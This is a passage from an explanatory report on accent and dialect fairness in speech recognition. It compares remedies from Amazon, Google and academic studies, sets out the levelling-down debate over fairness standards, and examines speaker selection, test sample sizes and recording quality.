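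Developers can also restrict fine-tuning to one part of the network, but the part that matters most for accents may be the riskiest to change. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) found that adapting only the component that processes sound improved recognition of the new language but raised English WER to 31.3%, higher than adapting the whole network did. Adapting only the component that writes the text kept English WER at 18.3%.

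Separate modules can avoid this trade-off. Bagat and colleagues also tested their accent-specific modules for Whisper-small on audiobooks read by native speakers. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Second-language WER | Native WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.77% | 5.78% | 138% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 12.21% | 7.90% | 55% |
| One small added module | 12.32% | 6.32% | 95% |
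| A module for each accent, averaged | 11.77% | 5.81% | 103% |

The accent-specific modules caused no statistically significant loss for native speakers, while full fine-tuning raised their word error rate by more than a third. That increase is the main reason full fine-tuning looks far better than the modules when judged by the relative gap between native and second-language speakers. The two groups read different texts, so the gap does not reflect accent alone. Full fine-tuning also did worse than the original model on second-language accents left out of training.

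There is little evidence from accented speech that larger networks lose less on old accents when they learn a new one, though their extra capacity should help. In *PAREDA*, initial fine-tuning on GLOBE, another collection of accented English, raised WER on the research discussions for all four sizes of Whisper. The increase was 1.8 points for the smallest model, 3.0 and 2.4 for the middle two, and 1.0 for the largest, so it did not shrink steadily with size.

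### What should count as success

The best model depends on the standard used to judge it:

| Standard | Amazon | Google, main test | Bagat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest relative gap | Cohort input | Southern data only | Fine-tuning all parameters |
| Lowest WER for the worst-served group | Cohort input | All selected data | Accent-specific modules |
| No group made worse | Original model | All selected data | Accent-specific modules |
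| Lowest average WER | Original model | All selected data | Accent-specific modules |

If the goal were the smallest gap, Google could have met it by adding errors to mainstream speakers' transcripts until their WER reached 6.5%, without improving any AAE speaker's transcript. Critics of fairness rules that require equal error rates argue that, in machine learning generally, such rules can favour a model that harms some groups and helps none.

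Philosophers call this the levelling down objection. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, from deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only when it results from injustice. Parfit argues that the objection defeats the telic view, which implies that making everyone equally badly off would be an improvement in one respect. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, imagines a world where half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make the world more equal, but many people find it abominable to call that better in any way.

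Temkin nevertheless defends telic egalitarianism. He argues that the objection depends on the assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He rejects this assumption partly because it conflicts with other ideals, such as the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. Temkin thinks inequality is unfair, and therefore bad in one respect, even if removing it would do more harm than good.

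Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can oppose levelling down overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not rescue their view, because a moral theory should also be plausible about which facts make an outcome better or worse. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020) argues that the objection leaves inequality very little weight on one way of measuring it, even for people who hold such mixed views.

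A deontic egalitarian can avoid the objection. If a company caused the gap by neglecting some speakers when it collected data, those speakers can reasonably demand better recognition, but making recognition worse for others would not remedy the neglect.

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, the size of the gap doesn't matter in itself, and a developer must decide how much extra weight to give errors for the worst-served group. For Amazon's oversampling to be worthwhile at the published figures, avoiding an error for a bottom-cohort speaker would have to matter about 25 times as much as avoiding one for anyone else. For the cohort input to be worthwhile, it would have to matter about 13 times as much.

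Those ratios are high mainly because the bottom cohort is so small. The effects per speaker look more favourable. If the error rates inferred above are right, oversampling gave a bottom-cohort speaker one fewer wrong word in every 200 and a top-cohort speaker one more in every 1,000. Someone who gives the worst-served group absolute priority would accept this trade however large the top cohort was, but would also have to accept a large loss for everyone else in return for a tiny gain for that group.

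A rule that no group may become worse off prevents developers from raising error rates for some speakers to lower them for others. But it also entitles each group to at least its current accuracy, even if that accuracy resulted from an unbalanced dataset. The rule is hard to apply strictly because, with enough groups, random variation will make at least one look slightly worse after almost any retraining. Developers therefore have to decide how large a measured loss must be to count.

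The accuracy gap itself matters most when speakers compete with each other. Lin and colleagues distinguish systems that work less well for a group from systems whose errors deprive people of opportunities, such as jobs. If an employer ranks applicants using automatic transcripts, making recognition worse for the better-served applicants could improve the others' chances, although making the transcripts more accurate would be a better way to help them. When people dictate messages or use a voice assistant, one speaker's errors rarely help another.

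Some researchers on fairness in machine learning therefore prefer minimum standards to equal error rates. A developer could set a maximum WER for every group, which would give it a reason to improve recognition for the worst-served speakers but no reason to make it worse for others. With a limit of 6.2% on Google's main test, the southern-only model and the model trained on all the data would both pass, and the developer could choose the second because it is more accurate for both groups. But the limit is hard to choose. At 6.5%, the original recogniser would also have passed, and the standard would have given Google no reason to improve it.

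## Whether the right speakers are found and tested

To help an underserved group and check that the help worked, a developer needs to know which recordings come from that group. Companies rarely hold accent labels for their users, so Amazon and Google relied on substitutes. Each company used its substitute to choose both the extra training speech and the test speech. If the substitute picks the wrong speakers, the remedy targets the wrong people, and the test can't reveal the error because its speakers were chosen the same way.

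### Finding speakers by where they live

Amazon's ZIP code rule uses public census data and the device's approximate location. Dheram and colleagues acknowledge that census categories may have little to do with speech, that everyone in a ZIP code gets the same label, and that people who own a voice assistant may not resemble their neighbours. Many countries also lack suitable census data.

The rule probably misses most of the group too. The bottom cohort was 0.8% of the population in Amazon's data. If 10% of that population shared the census characteristic, at most 8% of the people who shared it could live in the chosen ZIP codes. The characteristic is unnamed, so the true figure is unknown. People who live where at least three-quarters of residents share the characteristic may also speak differently from the rest of the group.

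Amazon's audio classifier detected the cohort's speech features in only 40% of the extra speech from these ZIP codes. This is a reason to doubt the ZIP code rule, but 40% is a poor estimate of how many residents have the accent, because Amazon trained the classifier on the ZIP code labels themselves and the figure depends on the chosen threshold. Dheram and colleagues don't report how much speech from other ZIP codes passed the same threshold. The chosen areas would be much more distinctive if that figure were 5% than if it were 30%.

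Veliche and Fung, at Meta, concluded that both geography and self-reported ethnicity are poor guides to accent. They point out that people living in one region may have grown up elsewhere. Their plots of voice recordings also showed regional US accents overlapping and Hispanic speakers near either white or Black speakers. The plots are weak evidence about accent, though, because the network used to make them had learned to identify individuals and may have ignored pronunciations that many people share.

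The objection to using ethnicity to identify speakers of African American English (AAE) would hold even without those plots. Not all Black Americans use AAE, and *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion recognition software, adds that some people who use it are not Black.

### Finding speakers by voice

Amazon's second method grouped speakers by voice, without census data. A neural network turned each recording of the wake word into a list of numbers describing the voice, and the team averaged these for each speaker. An algorithm then used the averages to sort the speakers into 50 clusters. The team ranked the clusters by the recogniser's average confidence and made the lowest 10% the bottom cohort.

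| Method | Bottom cohort's share of the population | Relative gap in word error rate (WER) |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP codes | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| Voice clusters | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Both gaps come from the same recogniser, an older design than the one in the oversampling experiment. If the figures are comparable, the voice clusters account for far more of the excess errors than the ZIP code cohort does. If each cohort's share of speech also matches its share of the population, bringing the ZIP code cohort's WER down to everyone else's would lower the average WER by about 0.3%, and doing the same for the voice clusters would lower it by about 6%.

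However, the two gaps come from different datasets, which Dheram and colleagues describe only as similar. They also do not analyse who the speakers in the clusters are. A cluster could contain people who share an accent, but it could also contain children, people with hoarse voices or people who keep the device in a noisy kitchen. One short word contains few of the sounds that distinguish accents. Training on more accented speech would help only some of these people. Amazon tested its remedies only on the ZIP code cohort.

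Other companies may not be allowed to use either method. Meta's privacy rules barred Veliche and Fung from using ZIP codes and from extracting voice descriptions from speech to an assistant. They also could not use speaker information in training, so they did not know which groups their data contained and could not balance it.

### Google's dialect classifier

A dialect classifier listens for the variety itself, so it can separate neighbours who speak differently. Two measures describe its accuracy. Precision is the proportion of the recordings it labels as AAE that really are AAE. Recall is the proportion of all the AAE recordings that it finds. Google's *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* gives both for three sets of voice searches:

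| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 79.4% | 30.6% |
| Verified development set, 200 recordings | 84.7% | 37.1% |
| Verified test set, 100 recordings | 89.0% | 94.7% |

The paper's introduction quotes only the last row. Google had used the development set to choose the classifier's thresholds, which normally makes results look better on that set than on new recordings. Here recall was far lower on the development set, at 37% compared with 95%. Small samples are very unlikely to explain this difference, so the recordings or the scoring probably differed in a way the Google team do not describe. For example, recordings that scored between 0.4 and 0.7 counted as neither AAE nor mainstream English, and leaving them out of one calculation but not another would change the recall.

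The choice of row affects how scarce AAE appears to be. The classifier labelled 2% of Google's human-transcribed southern searches as AAE. An estimate of the true share is

share labelled AAE × precision / recall

This gives 1.9% with the figures from the verified test set and 5.2% with those from the full set. AAE would be scarce in either case, but if the second estimate is right, the classifier missed more than two-thirds of it.

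Low recall matters little for the quantity of training data when the pool is as large as Google's, but it can make the data less varied. The classifier was trained on interviews from only three communities, so it may miss speakers from elsewhere or those who use only some features of the variety.

A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset a recording came from instead of the speaker's accent. Google trained its classifier with interviews as examples of AAE and Common Voice sentences as examples of other English, so the classifier could have separated them partly by microphone and speaking style. Google reduced this risk by adding YouTube recordings of both AAE and other English.

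*Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* reports that a classifier for six second-language accents was right 99.76% of the time on recordings from the collection it had trained on, but only 44.52% of the time on other collections. Part of the 99.76% came from recognising speakers rather than accents, since the same people appeared in training and testing. Classifiers tested on new speakers from the same collection averaged 81.4%. Classifiers trained only on the other collections scored below 17% on the original one, about the same as guessing among six accents. Adding confident machine labels lowered accuracy on a separate outside test from 42% to 38%.

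### Test speech chosen by the same rule

Google selected its main test set by the same rule as its training data, taking speech from the South with a classifier score of at least 0.7. The matched phrases also came from this test set. The fall in WER from 6.5% to 6.0% therefore applies to AAE that the classifier can find. Speakers it misses are absent from the AAE test, and most are also absent from the comparison test, which used low-scoring speech from other regions.

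If the classifier's full-set recall of 30.6% applies here, the result covers less than a third of AAE searches. The average improvement across all AAE searches would be 0.5 percentage points if the searches the classifier missed improved as much as those it found, about 0.15 points if they did not improve, and lower still if fine-tuning made recognition of them worse. The Google team recognise the problem and propose tests on speech that the classifier did not select.

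The size of the original gap is uncertain for the same reason. Missed speakers probably sound more like mainstream speakers, so leaving them out may make the gap look too large. But some recordings in the AAE test will not be AAE, which makes the gap look too small.

Amazon's test has the opposite fault. It includes everyone in the chosen ZIP codes, whether or not they have the accent, so it may understate the benefit for those who do. If all of the 5.0% reduction in errors came from the 40% of speech that the classifier picked out, and error rates were similar across the cohort at the start, errors in that speech fell by about 12%. If the reduction was spread evenly, it had little to do with accent. Dheram and colleagues do not report results for the two parts of the cohort separately.

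They also removed the 3.9% of recordings with the lowest confidence scores. These were typically noise, but some may have been clear recordings of unfamiliar accents. The bottom cohort's average confidence was 11.7% lower than the overall average, so the filter could have removed more of that cohort's difficult speech and made the gap look smaller.

### How many speakers a test needs

The bottom cohort's test set held two hours of speech. If that is 18,000 words and the WER was 10%, oversampling removed about 90 of 1,800 errors. The reliability of this result depends on how many people spoke those words, which Dheram and colleagues do not report. One person's errors tend to resemble each other, so if there were 20 speakers, most of the reduction could come from two or three of them. The top cohort's 31 hours don't help, because they contain no information about the bottom cohort.

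Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore recommend calculating a WER for each speaker and then averaging over speakers. They estimate the number needed in each group as

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the gap to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in a group. The two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real gap. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85. A gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 then require about 35 speakers per group. (Herron and colleagues call this a one-sided test, but 35 is the figure for a two-sided one. A one-sided test needs 28.) A gap of 5 points would require about 140.

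Recording more words from each person makes each speaker's WER estimate more precise, but it doesn't reduce the differences between speakers.

A test of a remedy can be more efficient, because the old and new recognisers can transcribe the same recordings. The factor of 2 then disappears, and σ becomes the standard deviation, across speakers, of the change in WER. If σ is 3 points, detecting an average improvement of 0.5 points, about the size of Google's, requires about 280 speakers.

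### Recording quality

Even in a large test, a gap in error rates that seems to come from accent can come from differences in microphones. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) raises this objection to tests on CORAAL, the collection of AAE interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used in their 2020 audit. Researchers recorded the interviews at different times and with different equipment. According to Mojarad and Tang, the Detroit interviews date from 1966 and the Atlanta ones from 2017 and 2018. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates in the audit, were on tape.

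Li and colleagues found a documentary film with similar interviews of Princeville residents, recorded on professional equipment. Whisper-large-v2 had a WER of 56% on short stretches of the taped interviews and 29.31% on 316 stretches from the film. The WER for the film is close to the 25 to 27% for the two sites in Georgia, where researchers had used digital recorders.

This suggests that tape caused many of the errors, but the equipment wasn't the only difference. The people in the film may have spoken more formally for the camera, and an editor presumably chose passages that were easy to follow. Princeville speech was also the most distinctive in the collection. Small language models trained on the other sites generally predicted its text less accurately, and that result doesn't depend on sound quality. Dialect and recording quality both varied by site, so the audit's comparison between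 Princeville and Rochester can't separate their effects.

Two studies from 2026 checked Fair-Speech, Meta's set of voice commands, and found that noise does not explain the gap in errors between ethnic groups. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) estimated each recording's signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the voice relative to the background. They fitted a line relating this ratio to WER and examined the errors it did not explain. The gap remained in all 34 combinations of model and compression setting, and the ratio of the worst group's WER to the best group's rose by an average of 15%.

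The 34 results are not fully independent, since they all use the same recordings and closely related versions of Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues also warn that their measure does not capture echo or distortion.

Herron and colleagues instead removed recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, then compared groups of speakers who differed in only one recorded characteristic. The apparent effects of age and gender disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates on all three recognisers. This also answers the concern that men were overrepresented among the set's Black speakers. Their exclusion of speakers with extreme error rates calls for caution, because a test of fairness should not discard the people with the worst recognition without checking why it was so poor.

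Neither the Amazon study nor the Google study rules out recording quality as a cause of gaps elsewhere. Amazon compared noise levels between its cohorts, but the Google team report no such check. Lin and colleagues report in their survey that noise harms recognition more for some groups than for others, and that there are few systematic comparisons across devices.

### Speakers and recordings absent from training

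Recording conditions can also make a remedy look more general than it is. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on part of CORAAL and lowered its average WER on the rest from 34.35% to 27.15%. On the Princeville film, the same fine-tuning raised WER from 29.31% to 82.07%, even though the training data included people from that town. A developer who tested only on CORAAL would have missed this failure. Li and colleagues did not expect the rise and do not break down the errors. The film has only 316 stretches of speech, so text that Whisper repeated or invented could account for much of it.

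Amazon and Google tested only on speech from their own services. Their results may hold for those services, but they do not show that an AAE speaker would get better captions or dictation. Neither company says it kept test speakers out of the training data, which is hard to do with anonymous recordings.

Academic tests on accents absent from the fine-tuning data have given mixed results. Lee and colleagues' mixture of experts improved recognition of such accents, while Bagat and colleagues' full fine-tuning made it worse.

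Developers seldom look for such failures. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the technical reports for ten families of recognisers, and only 12 took accent diversity into account. For their own comparison, they chose collections that none of the developers had used as benchmarks, so developers could not have tuned their systems to the test, though some of the recordings could still have been in the training data. They started with 39 collections and kept four, after excluding those that lacked accent labels or native speakers for comparison, had too many noisy recordings, or could not be obtained in time.

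### A test that would avoid these faults

A sounder test would recruit speakers rather than search a company's recordings for them. Under the assumptions above, about 300 AAE speakers from several regions and as many speakers of mainstream English from the same places would be enough to detect a change of half a point. That scale is realistic, since Meta recruited almost 600 people for Fair-Speech. None of the test speakers should appear in the training data or in the recordings used to set a classifier's threshold.

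Speakers could describe their own variety, and linguists could then measure how many AAE features each speaker uses. Scott and colleagues took a similar approach in the Pacific Northwest, linking recognition errors to pronunciation features that researchers had annotated. Some features are hard to label. Mojarad and Tang asked two people to mark whether speakers had shortened consonant clusters, and the two agreed on only 60.3% of 2,714 examples. Their kappa was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A missing "is" or "are" is much easier to identify, because a careful transcript shows it. The test should therefore use several annotators for pronunciation features and report errors on particular features as well as overall WER.

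The setting also matters, because people may shift towards standard English with a stranger. For this reason, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only 48 CORAAL interviews, all by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well. A test could record each person talking with a friend and giving a set of voice commands. Both tasks would be recorded on the same two devices, one good and one ordinary, to separate the effect of the microphone from that of the accent. Transcribers who know the variety would write the reference transcripts.

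The developer should test the recogniser in the form that customers will use, because shrinking a model can harm some groups more than others, and a test of the full model would miss this. Ginjala and colleagues found that removing half of Whisper-large-v3's parameters raised WER on Fair-Speech by 7.89 points for Black speakers and 0.43 points for Asian speakers.

Finally, the developer could run the dialect classifier on the AAE speakers after recruiting them, and report the change in WER separately for those it identifies and those it misses. If WER falls for both groups, the selection method has done little harm. If it falls only for the first, the developer needs another way to find the speakers the classifier misses.
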